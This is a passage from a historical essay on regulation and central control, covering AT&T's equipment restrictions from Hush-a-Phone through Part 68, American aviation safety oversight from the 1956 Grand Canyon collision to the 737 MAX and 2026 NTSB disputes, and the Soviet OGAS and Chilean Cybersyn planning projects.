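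A federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 1956. Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, noted that AT&T did not object to customers cupping a hand around the mouthpiece and speaking quietly. This muffled the voice at least as much as the device did, and in both cases the muffling affected only the two people on the call. He held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Under this test, the telephone company could stop customers from harming other users but not from accepting lower sound quality on their own calls.

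Bazelon also criticised the procedure in a footnote. AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while a competitor could not sell any until the FCC gave permission. He wrote that this "seems inherently unfair", especially when the FCC took four years to decide. AT&T benefited from the delay whether or not its claim about harm was true.

Little changed at first after 1956, which Tran (2019), in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, calls an important turning point in telecommunications history. In February 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow any device that did not injure its employees, its equipment or the public's use of the telephone. AT&T's revised tariff allowed some harmless accessories but still banned any direct electrical connection and any device that linked AT&T's lines to another communications system. The FCC let the tariff take effect.

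### The Carterfone

Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. The device linked telephones to two-way radios. An operator placed the handset in its cradle, and it carried voices between the two without any electrical connection to the telephone line. AT&T warned customers that they could lose their service for using a Carterfone. Carter sued under the antitrust laws, and the court asked the FCC to decide first whether the tariff was reasonable.

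An FCC hearing examiner found that the Carterfone was useful and had no material adverse effect on the telephone system, and ruled that AT&T could no longer ban it. But he would have kept the general ban on such devices because he feared "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network".

In June 1968 the commissioners went further and struck down the whole ban. Johnson (1968), in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, wrote for the FCC that nobody had shown the risk the examiner described to be substantial, and that the tariff had been unlawful from the start because it banned "harmless as well as harmful devices". AT&T could not argue that it hadn't known the Carterfone was harmless, because it had banned the device without considering its effect. Regulatory capture might explain the FCC's earlier support for AT&T, but not this decision.

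AT&T had argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for making the system work. It also warned that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. Johnson replied that AT&T could set reasonable standards for outside equipment and revise them as the network changed. Anyone whose device no longer met the standard would have to rebuild it or stop using it.

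### The rented box

AT&T did not adopt such standards. In October 1968 it filed a new tariff that let customers connect their own equipment, but only through a box called a protective connecting arrangement, which AT&T would supply, install and maintain at the customer's expense. Twenty-nine parties responded. One of their main objections, as the FCC later summarised it, was that AT&T was still assuming harm in advance. The FCC's *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) let the tariff take effect without approving it, and Johnson dissented.

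The box cost about $6 a month, while renting an ordinary telephone from AT&T cost about $1.25, so buying a telephone from anyone else made little financial sense. Litton, a competitor, estimated that the box added between 8 and 35 percent to its customers' costs for office telephone systems. Litton also described two Atlanta hotels that used the same brand of switchboard. The hotel that leased its switchboard from AT&T, which had bought it from the manufacturer, did not need a box, but the hotel that bought directly from the manufacturer did. As with the truck limits in Texas and Louisiana, the same equipment fell under different rules depending on whose business it threatened.

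### The Academy's study

In 1969 the FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences for a technical assessment of whether the boxes were necessary, whether customers' equipment could safely send dialling and other control signals, and what standards could replace the boxes. The Academy appointed a panel of fifteen, which included a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, an assistant vice president of AT&T, and people from Xerox, the computer maker Univac and other companies outside the Bell System.

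The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled connection would be harmful and concluded that the company's limits on signals had a sound technical basis. But it found that the FCC could adequately protect the network with AT&T's box, with a set of standards and an authorised body to certify equipment, installation and maintenance, or with both. The panel saw no technical reason why either remedy would hold back innovation much, and it considered the choice between them an economic and social question outside its remit.

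AT&T later presented the study as an endorsement of the box, although the Academy's letter to the FCC did not rank either remedy above the other. The Academy also wrote that engineers could specify the harms and the protections clearly enough for people "with normal technical competencies" to act on them. This further weakened AT&T's position because it implied that other organisations could also judge whether a telephone was safe to connect.

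The panel concluded that customers' equipment could harm the network, but its study did not show how often this happened or how serious the harm was.

### AT&T's case for undivided control

AT&T's best argument was about small faults that nobody could trace. A little crosstalk or an occasional wrong number might not bother the customer whose equipment caused it, but thousands of such faults could make the service worse for everyone. Certifying a device when it was new would not prevent a bad installation or a worn part from causing trouble later. If the telephone company owned the whole connection, it was responsible for finding and fixing the fault, whereas under divided ownership it and the equipment maker could blame each other.

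AT&T also feared that setting and enforcing standards for its competitors' products would expose it to antitrust suits. This concern was fair, but it was a reason to give the job to someone else. Several state utility commissions sided with AT&T in supporting the box, as did the joint board of federal and state regulators that the FCC set up in 1972. State regulators had their own reason to worry about competition, because revenue from telephone equipment helped keep local rates low.

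In September 1973, AT&T's chairman, John deButts, told a meeting of state regulators that the network was "too valuable a resource to risk" on divided responsibility. AT&T then formally opposed certification. It told the FCC that trouble reports were more common on lines with customer-owned equipment, by at least 50 percent for private lines between cities and over 25 percent for ordinary telephone lines. These figures did not show what had caused the trouble or whether it had affected anyone else. A customer's broken telephone can produce a trouble report without harming the network. According to Oakes, AT&T officials conceded that the studies did not "prove anything".

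AT&T also reported a more persuasive figure, that 8.5 percent of customers who used their own data transmitters on certain private lines were exceeding the power limit. This suggests that some people would break a rule if nobody tested their equipment, which supports mandatory testing at least as strongly as it supports AT&T's box.

### The antitrust cases

Litton began selling office telephone systems in 1971, left the business in early 1974 and sued AT&T. Its best evidence came from AT&T's own files. In early 1968, AT&T had asked a task force to build "the strongest possible case to resist customer ownership of telephone equipment". Even this group rejected a connecting box, calling it "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier", and recommended technical standards for customers' equipment. An internal report in 1971 said AT&T had a credibility gap, because telephone companies found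 it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm". The next year, another report to management recommended dropping the box.

The jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and, after further deliberation, that it had also filed the original tariff in bad faith. In 1983 the appeals court upheld damages of about $92 million, tripled by law to about $277 million. Oakes noted that nobody had proved, either before the FCC or at the trial, that competitors' equipment had actually harmed the network.

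The appeals court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton. AT&T blamed Litton's failure on weak products, poor staffing and a bribery scandal in which Litton officials had paid to win contracts. Litton's lawyers had also withheld documents during the case, and the court punished the company by denying it legal fees of more than $10 million. But even if AT&T had sincerely believed the box was necessary, requiring it would have been excessive, since the Academy had identified another adequate remedy.

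The Justice Department had brought its own antitrust case in November 1974. Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*, reviewed the government's evidence before AT&T had presented its defence. The government's witnesses conceded that poor equipment could harm the network, but Greene concluded that the evidence so far did not show harm serious enough to justify a practice so damaging to competition. By deciding who got a box, when and at what price, AT&T could control which companies entered the market.

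The two sides settled in January 1982, before Greene reached a final judgment on AT&T's conduct. AT&T agreed to give up its twenty-two local telephone companies and did so at the start of 1984. It kept its long-distance business and Western Electric, and it could now enter unregulated markets. Western Electric no longer shared an owner with the companies that controlled customers' local lines.

### Registration under Part 68

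By then, the FCC had already replaced the box with a registration programme, known as Part 68 after its place in the federal rules. It adopted the programme in November 1975, when it found AT&T's tariff "unnecessarily restrictive", and extended it to office systems in 1976. Legal challenges delayed these changes until October 1977. The FCC at first required built-in protective circuits for office systems, but dropped this requirement in 1978.

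The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) explains how registration worked. The FCC published technical limits, which it had largely taken from the telephone companies' own internal standards. A manufacturer showed that its product met them and registered it, and the telephone companies then had to let customers connect it. The rules protected against four kinds of harm:

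1. electrical danger to telephone workers
2. damage to the telephone company's equipment
3. malfunctions in its billing equipment
4. worse service for anyone other than the user and the person at the other end of the call

The last rule closely follows Bazelon's reasoning about the Hush-A-Phone. A manufacturer could sell a telephone that made its owner sound terrible, as long as it did not disturb other people's calls.

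Registration addressed the same electrical hazards as the box, but AT&T no longer decided which competitors' products people could use. AT&T had warned that certification would "inevitably lead to the uncontrolled connection" of customers' equipment. But in 2000 the FCC reported that the rules had helped create a competitive market with lower prices and many new products, including computer modems.

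The evidence on harm is less complete than the evidence on competition. In 1975, before registration began, the FCC noted that various customers had long used competitors' equipment without a box, and that nobody had demonstrated harm to the network. The best-known abuse was by phone phreaks, who in the 1960s and 1970s deliberately imitated the 2,600-hertz control tone to make free calls. AT&T's restrictions did not stop them. Minor faults are harder to count, as AT&T had pointed out, because someone has to observe the crosstalk or wrong number when it happens.

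The good results also don't prove that the danger was imaginary. In 1999 the FCC asked whether it could abolish the technical limits. Telephone companies and equipment manufacturers, who had fought each other for decades, agreed that badly designed equipment could still harm the network and that all four protections were necessary. A Texas consumer office added that the market would not solve the problem, because a manufacturer does not bear the full cost when its product disrupts other people's service.

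Registration had its own drawbacks. The FCC had to change federal regulations whenever new technology exceeded the limits in them, and it issued temporary waivers for products such as early high-speed internet equipment. Under the FCC's *Common carrier services*, a rule that took effect in February 2001, private industry bodies took over the technical standards and product approvals. This could have allowed established companies to write rules against newcomers again, but the FCC kept the final say over disputes. It presumes that the industry's published standards are valid, but anyone who disagrees can petition it to review them from scratch (FCC, 2020).

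## American aviation safety, a central authority that others could check

The FCC could protect the telephone network by publishing technical limits and letting any manufacturer meet them. Standards alone cannot keep aircraft apart, because two airworthy planes with competent crews can still collide if nobody is tracking both.

On 30 June 1956 two airliners left Los Angeles three minutes apart on routes that crossed near the Grand Canyon. Trans World Airlines (TWA) planned to fly at 19,000 feet and United at 21,000. The TWA crew later asked to climb to 21,000 feet. Controllers refused because the United plane was in the way. They warned the crew about the other flight but let them fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, which put TWA at 21,000 feet anyway. The planes collided, killing all 128 people on board.

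*Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, an account by the FAA, which the crash helped to create, shows how little the rules required of controllers. About eighteen minutes before the collision, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both planes were at the same altitude and would cross the same line at the same minute. The controller did not have to warn them, because they were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots were responsible for watching for other planes. Radar covered only the areas around large airports. Military and civilian aircraft used separate control systems, and the civilian agency was a weak and underfunded part of the Commerce Department. Eighty mid-air collisions had occurred in the country between 1950 and 1955, though none between two large airliners.

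Congress still took two years to act. A presidential adviser proposed an independent aviation agency in May 1957, but according to *Air Law*, a legal note on the resulting Act, it took "several major air tragedies" to awaken Congress. Two of them were collisions between military and civilian planes, within a month of each other in the spring of 1958. President Eisenhower asked for a unified system in June and signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August.

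### What the 1958 Act granted

The Act created the Federal Aviation Agency, renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1967. The agency controlled the airspace for both military and civilian flights, wrote the safety rules, licensed pilots and mechanics, and certified airlines. A manufacturer needed its approval for the design of a new aircraft, the factory's production methods and each finished plane. In an emergency the agency could suspend a certificate immediately and so ground a whole fleet.

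These powers matched the danger fairly well. Two control systems that do not share information cannot reliably keep their planes apart, so somebody had to run a single system. Passengers cannot inspect an engine before boarding, and people on the ground never agreed to take the risk of a crash.

Congress also did not give the new agency power over which airlines could fly which routes or what they could charge. That power stayed with an older body, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). Stigler pointed out in 1971 that the CAB had not allowed a single new major airline since 1938. When Congress ended controls on routes and fares in 1978, it could leave the safety rules in place because a different agency ran them.

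The separation did not keep commercial interests out entirely. C. R. Smith, the president of American Airlines, had been fighting his pilots over compulsory retirement at 60. In 1959 he asked Elwood Quesada, the agency's first administrator, for a federal age limit. Quesada set it at 60. Pilots do become less fit to fly as they get older, but there was little medical evidence for that particular age. Quesada joined American's board after leaving office, and the limit stayed at 60 until Congress raised it to 65 in 2007.

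### Investigators who cannot make rules

The CAB also investigated accidents until 1967, when Congress gave the job to a new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives* puts the board's first staff at 185, all from the CAB. The board relied on the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, for money and administrative support. This was awkward because its investigators often had to criticise the FAA. EBSCO's *National Transportation Safety Board and Forensics* describes the early board as open to political manipulation.

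The FAA could easily disregard the NTSB's advice, as it did with the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA let the manufacturer make repairs voluntarily instead of ordering them. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

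Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act later that year, reasoning that investigators who may have to blame a government agency should not belong to one. The NTSB left the department on 1 April 1975. It hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended, but it still cannot order the FAA or an airline to change anything. This limits its influence, but it also leaves investigators with no rules of their own to defend when a plane crashes.

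By 2017 the board had made more than 14,500 recommendations on all forms of transport. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Video Celebrates Fifty Years of Safety Advances* (2017), more than 80 percent had led to favourable action. That figure slightly overstates the board's influence, because it counts a new warning label the same as a redesigned door, and regulators are most likely to reject the expensive recommendations.

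### Reports the regulator cannot trace

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the crew and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that a United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

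The FAA set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish people who used it. But pilots had good reason to be wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. As *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* explains, the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to act as an "honest broker". NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

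The FAA pays for the system, while NASA receives the reports, removes the names and analyses them. The FAA may not ask NASA who was involved, and NASA may not disclose it. People who report within ten days get limited immunity from FAA penalties, but not for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The pilots' association AOPA credits James Dow, then the FAA's acting head, with insisting on strong immunity despite a bureaucratic fight. The law names NASA as the recipient, so officials cannot quietly hand the reports to a less independent body.

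Immunity lets some careless pilots escape a penalty. Voluntary reports also do not measure how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent. Still, the FAA gave up evidence against individuals to learn about hazards it would otherwise have missed. The AEC had done nearly the opposite when it classified medical experiments to avoid lawsuits.

### The duty to promote

Like the AEC, the FAA had to promote the industry it regulated. This became a scandal after 11 May 1996, when a ValuJet plane caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. The fire had started in a cargo hold with no smoke detector. After a fire in 1988, the NTSB had recommended detectors and fire suppression for such holds, but the FAA had decided they would cost too much. Three months before the crash, FAA staff had also proposed that ValuJet go through certification again, but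 the agency had not acted.

Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* traces the change in the law to the criticism that followed. In October 1996 Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote the airline industry. But the legislators who negotiated the final text said they meant only to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the FAA's organisation or functions. Congress had broken up the AEC to solve the same problem, but here it mostly changed the wording of the law. The FAA's decision on cargo holds was remedied more directly in 1998, when the agency finally required detectors and fire suppression in them.

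### How much safer flying became

In 2024, Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and his colleague Jan Reig Torra published estimates of airline passengers' risk of death worldwide. Between 1968 and 1977, about one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded. Between 2018 and 2022, about one died for every 13.7 million, a rate about 39 times lower. This record helps explain why people often propose aviation as a model for regulating AI.

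Figures for a single country and year are much less reliable. In 1993 scheduled American airlines had one fatal accident, in which a propeller struck a ground crew member. The FAA's history gives the fatal accident rate as 0.013 per 100,000 departures, or about one in 7.7 million, the lowest since 1980. The next year, two USAir crashes killed 169 people. According to Defense Daily's *Fatal U.S. Airline Accident Rate Plunges*, American carriers had 16 fatal accidents and 800 deaths in fiscal years 1994 to 1996.

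In 1997 the Gore Commission, a White House inquiry into aviation safety and security, set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. The FAA and the industry formed a joint safety team, which used accident and incident data to choose improvements that airlines mostly adopted voluntarily. The team later reported that the risk of death had fallen by 83 percent by 2008. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, because the mid-1990s had been unusually bad. But the improvement lasted, and from February 2009 to January 2025 no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person.

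Regulation deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. Jet engines are more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, flight simulators improved training, and airlines lose customers after a crash. Risk also fell in many countries with different regulators, although those regulators often copied American rules. Particular rules provide better evidence than the overall trend. After Flight 514, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are about to fly into the ground, and such crashes became much rarer among American airlines. The FAA deserves only part of the credit for this, because a private company's engineers had invented the device and some airlines had already bought it.

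### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it has long allowed some of a manufacturer's employees to approve technical work on its behalf. Until the 2000s, the FAA appointed these employees and they reported to it. Under a system it adopted in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, the manufacturer chose them and they reported to its managers. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

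The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down repeatedly if that sensor failed. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a Lion Air plane crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed less than five months later, killing 157.

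*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what went wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a faulty MCAS within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required any. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing how powerful Boeing had made it.

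The investigators also obtained a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 percent had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In two disputes over other safety features, FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have fifteen more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed. It told pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

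Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its harshest phrases, such as ["grossly insufficient oversight"](), need some caution.

But other inquiries reached similar conclusions about the FAA's knowledge of MCAS. In October 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had too little information about the software to assess it independently. The inquiries disagreed more about delegation itself. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it.

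Congress took much the same view in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers may still choose employees to do certification work, but the FAA must approve each one. The law penalises managers who pressure them and protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. An outside panel created by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation against these employees harder but not impossible.

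The FAA already had the legal power to demand Boeing's test results, reject MCAS and ground the MAX, so more legal power would have made little difference. It lacked the independent knowledge to use that power well, and it had let Boeing supervise many of the people who were supposed to provide it. Too little independence therefore explains the failure better than too much central power. Centralisation did spread the mistake, because other countries had largely relied on the FAA's certificate, but those countries also helped to correct it. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, followed by Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

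### Boeing's return to self-certification

In January 2024 a panel flew off a 737 MAX in mid-air because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. Nobody died, and the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 of the planes a month. By the summer of 2026 it had raised the limit to 47. In July it also decided to let Boeing again issue the final airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished plane is safe to fly, for all its 737 MAX and 787 planes.

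In *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, Funk (2026) reports that Boeing and government inspectors had taken weekly turns at these checks since September 2025 and had reached similar findings. This was a sensible way to test whether the company could do the job, although Boeing knew the government was comparing the results. The certificates cover only finished planes, so the trial could not show whether Boeing would be more open about a flaw in a new design.

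### The Washington collision and the safety board

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter crew had told the controller that they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it, so avoiding a collision depended on one crew seeing another aircraft, as it had over the Grand Canyon. The NTSB soon found 85 earlier cases, in just over three years of records, in which a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close near the airport. The FAA had data that showed the danger but had not acted on it.

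The NTSB has continued to press the FAA in public. In September 2026 it judged 11 of the agency's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, as Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* (DCA is the airport's code). In one dispute, the board wants the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. In July the board also urged Congress to reconcile rival House and Senate safety bills. Close calls continued, and Skores (2026) described one that August in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter*.

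The board's independence has weakened. The White House removed one of its five members, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 and another, Todd Inman, in March 2026. It accused Inman of drinking on the job and harassing staff, which he denied (Funk, 2026, *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct*). Misconduct would be a legitimate reason for dismissal, but aviation experts quoted in Flying's *NTSB Member Says He Was Fired by White House* considered the two removals an unusual degree of presidential interference.

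The courts have given the board little protection. In 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from being fired at will, as CBS News reports in *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. A judge later ruled against Brown, as Moore (2026) describes in *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*. In August the vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced that he would retire on 2 October. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, noted that this would leave three members unless a new member joined first, and the board needs three to exercise its powers.

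## Two cybernetic plans for running an economy, the Soviet OGAS and Chile's Cybersyn

Unlike air traffic control, an economy has no single agreed purpose. Scientists in the Soviet Union and Chile nevertheless tried to build control systems for whole economies in the 1960s and 1970s, using cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. The Soviet plan, OGAS (the All-State Automated System), would have linked thousands of computing centres, but the government never built it as designed. Chile's Project Cybersyn connected factories to a single mainframe computer by telex, a network of machines for sending typed messages. It was still unfinished when a military coup ended it in 1973.

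The designers of both plans promised stability, efficiency and relief for overloaded planners. Safety was not their main argument, so the two cases reveal little about how governments exaggerate danger. They help more with the question of whether the design of a control system can limit the power of the people who own it, because designers on both projects said they wanted to spread decisions around, yet both systems would have given a central government much better information.

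### Kitov's two letters

Soviet planners told factories what to make, how much to make and which materials to use. Managers earned bonuses for meeting their targets, but a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. Many managers therefore hid spare capacity and hoarded materials, and the planners had to work from figures they knew were unreliable.

Colonel Anatoly Kitov was deputy head of the Defence Ministry's main computing centre. In January 1959 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing a national network of computing centres to manage the economy. Kitov, Shilov and Silantiev (2015), in *Anatoly Kitov*, report that the letter prompted some decisions to develop computers, but the leadership did not support the network. That autumn Kitov wrote again, with a detailed plan now known as the Red Book. This time he also strongly criticised his own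 ministry's leaders for being slow to build and use computers.

Kitov's plan relied on the ministry's help. The armed forces would need a large network in wartime but leave much of it idle in peacetime, so he suggested that civilians use the spare capacity for economic problems. According to historian Slava Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the military did not want to combine the two functions in its facilities. The authorities rejected the plan, expelled Kitov from the Communist Party and removed him from his post, and the army soon discharged him. He had apparently not been punished for proposing a national network in his first letter, so this punishment was probably for attacking his superiors and asking them to share their computers.

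### What Glushkov proposed

Kitov's friend Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea. In 1962 he estimated that without reform the planning bureaucracy would grow almost fortyfold by 1980 and require the entire adult population to staff it. The trend he was extending could not have continued that far, but planners were overloaded. Loren Graham, in *The Uneasy History of the Soviet Internet*, describes the hope that linked computers could manage from Moscow what people alone could not.

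Glushkov's design had three levels. About 20,000 local centres, in factories and other workplaces, would record production and supplies. They would send the data to 100 to 200 regional centres in large cities, and a national centre in Moscow would use the results to draw up and adjust the plan. The state would still decide what to produce, as CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains, but computer models would help it predict shortages and surpluses. Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments. Like Hubbert's energy certificates, these would have let the administration record what people bought. The president of the Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, advised him to leave this out because it would provoke opposition.

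People have described OGAS as both centralised and decentralised. A Times Higher Education review of *How Not to Network a Nation* calls it "rigidly directed", but Glushkov intended any authorised user to be able to contact any other without going through Moscow. This would have made the network more flexible for a factory engineer who needed a part from another region. Moscow would still have decided who was authorised, though, so officials could have withdrawn the engineer's access.

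Glushkov put the cost at 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and promised a return of at least 100 billion. He warned that the project would be harder than the Soviet space and nuclear programmes combined. The forecast return came from the project's chief promoter, and nobody had run a similar system on which to base it. His institute had installed a management system at a television factory in Lviv, but on a far smaller scale than a national economy would require.

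The country also had too few computers. A census in January 1970 counted about 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union and 62,500 in the United States, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). Putting one computer in each of Glushkov's local centres would have required more than three times the national stock.

In a simplified version of the planners' problem, each industry has to produce enough for consumers, the state and the other industries that use its product. This can be written as *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *x* is the list of outputs, *d* is the list of final uses, and *A* gives the amount of each product needed to make one unit of every other. The economist Alec Nove put the number of product groups in Soviet plans at about 48,000. The standard method for solving *n* equations of this kind takes about *n*³/3 multiplications, or 37 trillion for 48,000 groups. The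 BESM-6, the leading Soviet computer of the late 1960s, could do about a million operations a second, so it would have needed about fourteen months.

This overstates the difficulty, because most products need only a few inputs and planners could have settled for an approximate answer. Computers have also become millions of times faster since then. But faster calculation would not have solved the problem of false data. *Glushkov and His Ideas* (Pikhorovich, 2022), a sympathetic account, presents the removal of perverse incentives as the main idea of OGAS. The managers who had been hiding spare capacity would still have supplied many of the figures, though, and they would have had the same reasons to lie unless the state also changed how it rewarded them.

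### How the ministries reduced OGAS

A real-time record of the economy would have exposed the managers who padded their reports and the ministries that protected them. It also threatened the agencies whose importance came from collecting and passing on information. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) describes their resistance. In 1964 the Central Statistical Administration, which gathered economic data for the government, objected to Glushkov's draft and insisted its own network of data-processing stations was sufficient. The government then gave it the job of revising the plan. Some economists also opposed OGAS because they preferred to give factories more freedom and stronger profit incentives. They told the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that their reform would cost no more than the paper for the decree.

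Glushkov presented his case to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. By then the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, was competing with the Statistical Administration for control of the project. Garbuzov told the meeting that he had seen computers in Belarus switch lights and music on and off in hen houses to make the hens lay more eggs, and suggested that the country start with simple uses like that. Benjamin Peters reports a rumour that Garbuzov had privately warned Kosygin that the finance ministry would sabotage OGAS if the Statistical Administration ran it.

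Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, were the two men most likely to overrule Garbuzov, but neither attended. Yee's review of *How Not to Network a Nation* (2017) describes the result as neither full approval nor full rejection. The Politburo allowed ministries and factories to install more computers but dropped the part that mattered most to Glushkov, a single national system for managing the economy. The next Five-Year Plan did little for computing, and RAND, an American research organisation that followed Soviet computing, reported that Glushkov now called an overall network premature. He may have changed his mind or may have been repeating the official position.

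Each ministry then built its own systems, many of which could not exchange data. Kitov complained about this in a letter to Mikhail Gorbachev in October 1985. The Central Committee replied by telephone that the Party had more important tasks.

Historians explain the failure somewhat differently. Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames unregulated competition among self-interested institutions and contrasts it with the cooperative, state-funded research behind ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet. The contrast is a little unfair to the Soviet scientists, because ARPANET began in 1969 with four research sites that wanted to share computers and was not expected to run the American economy. Gerovitch puts more weight on the scientists' dependence on the state. In a passage quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), he writes that they tried to reform the government with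 a tool "whose uses the government itself defined". His explanation fits the events of 1964 especially well, because that year the government let an agency that stood to lose from the plan rewrite it.

The ministries kept the central leadership from gaining a powerful new tool, but they were protecting their own power. They argued in private, and Soviet citizens had no say. Nobody asked an independent body to try the system in one region and report the results. The Politburo therefore never learned whether the system would do what Glushkov promised, and many of the failings that he and Kitov had identified lasted as long as the Soviet Union did.

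### Beer's viable system model

Salvador Allende won Chile's presidency in 1970 on a promise to introduce socialism through elections and the existing constitution. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the major mining companies and 68 of the country's most important industries, but it had few people who knew how to manage them. Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that in July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency CORFO, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer for advice. Beer arrived in Santiago that November.

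Beer started from a rule, named after the cybernetician Ross Ashby, that limits what any controller can achieve with a given number of responses. Suppose a manager faces twelve kinds of breakdown and has three possible responses, and no response produces the same result for two different breakdowns. The manager can then reduce the results to four kinds at best, and would need twelve responses to get the same good result every time. An office in the capital cannot have a suitable response to everything that goes wrong in hundreds of factories, so the factories must deal with most problems themselves. Beer therefore saw local autonomy as a practical necessity, though he also favored it for political reasons.

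Beer's viable system model describes the functions he thought any organisation needs to survive, which he numbered from one to five. In *The Cybersystemic Praxis Demands Governance Innovations* (2015), Raúl Espejo, who had helped manage the Chilean project, gives them names that are easier to remember.

1. **Implementation:** The operating units do the actual work. In an industry, these are the factories.
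2. **Coordination:** Shared timetables and standards stop the units from disrupting one another, for example when two factories draw on the same supply of coal.
3. **Cohesion:** Managers divide money and materials among the units, agree on what each will deliver in return, and check through occasional audits that reports from below are accurate.
4. **Intelligence:** Planners study the outside world and the future, such as new technology or a fall in the price of copper.
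5. **Policy:** The people at the top decide what the organisation is for, and they settle conflicts between today's needs and tomorrow's.

The model repeats at every scale. A factory is an operating unit of its company and also has all five functions inside it. The company belongs to a sector, the sector to a branch of industry, and the branch to the nationalised economy. Each level should interfere with the one below only as much as needed to hold the larger organisation together.

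Beer later described explaining the model to Allende, who had trained as a doctor and easily followed its comparisons with the nervous system. When they reached the fifth function, Beer was about to say that it stood for the president, but Allende spoke first and said, "At last, the people." However, the diagram showed no way for the people to perform that function.

### The four parts of Cybersyn

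Chile's national computer centre had four mainframes, all in heavy demand, and could offer Beer time on only one. His team therefore built a communications network around a single computer. The previous government had bought 400 telex machines and left them in storage, so the team did not need to import any at first. Factories would telex their production figures every day.

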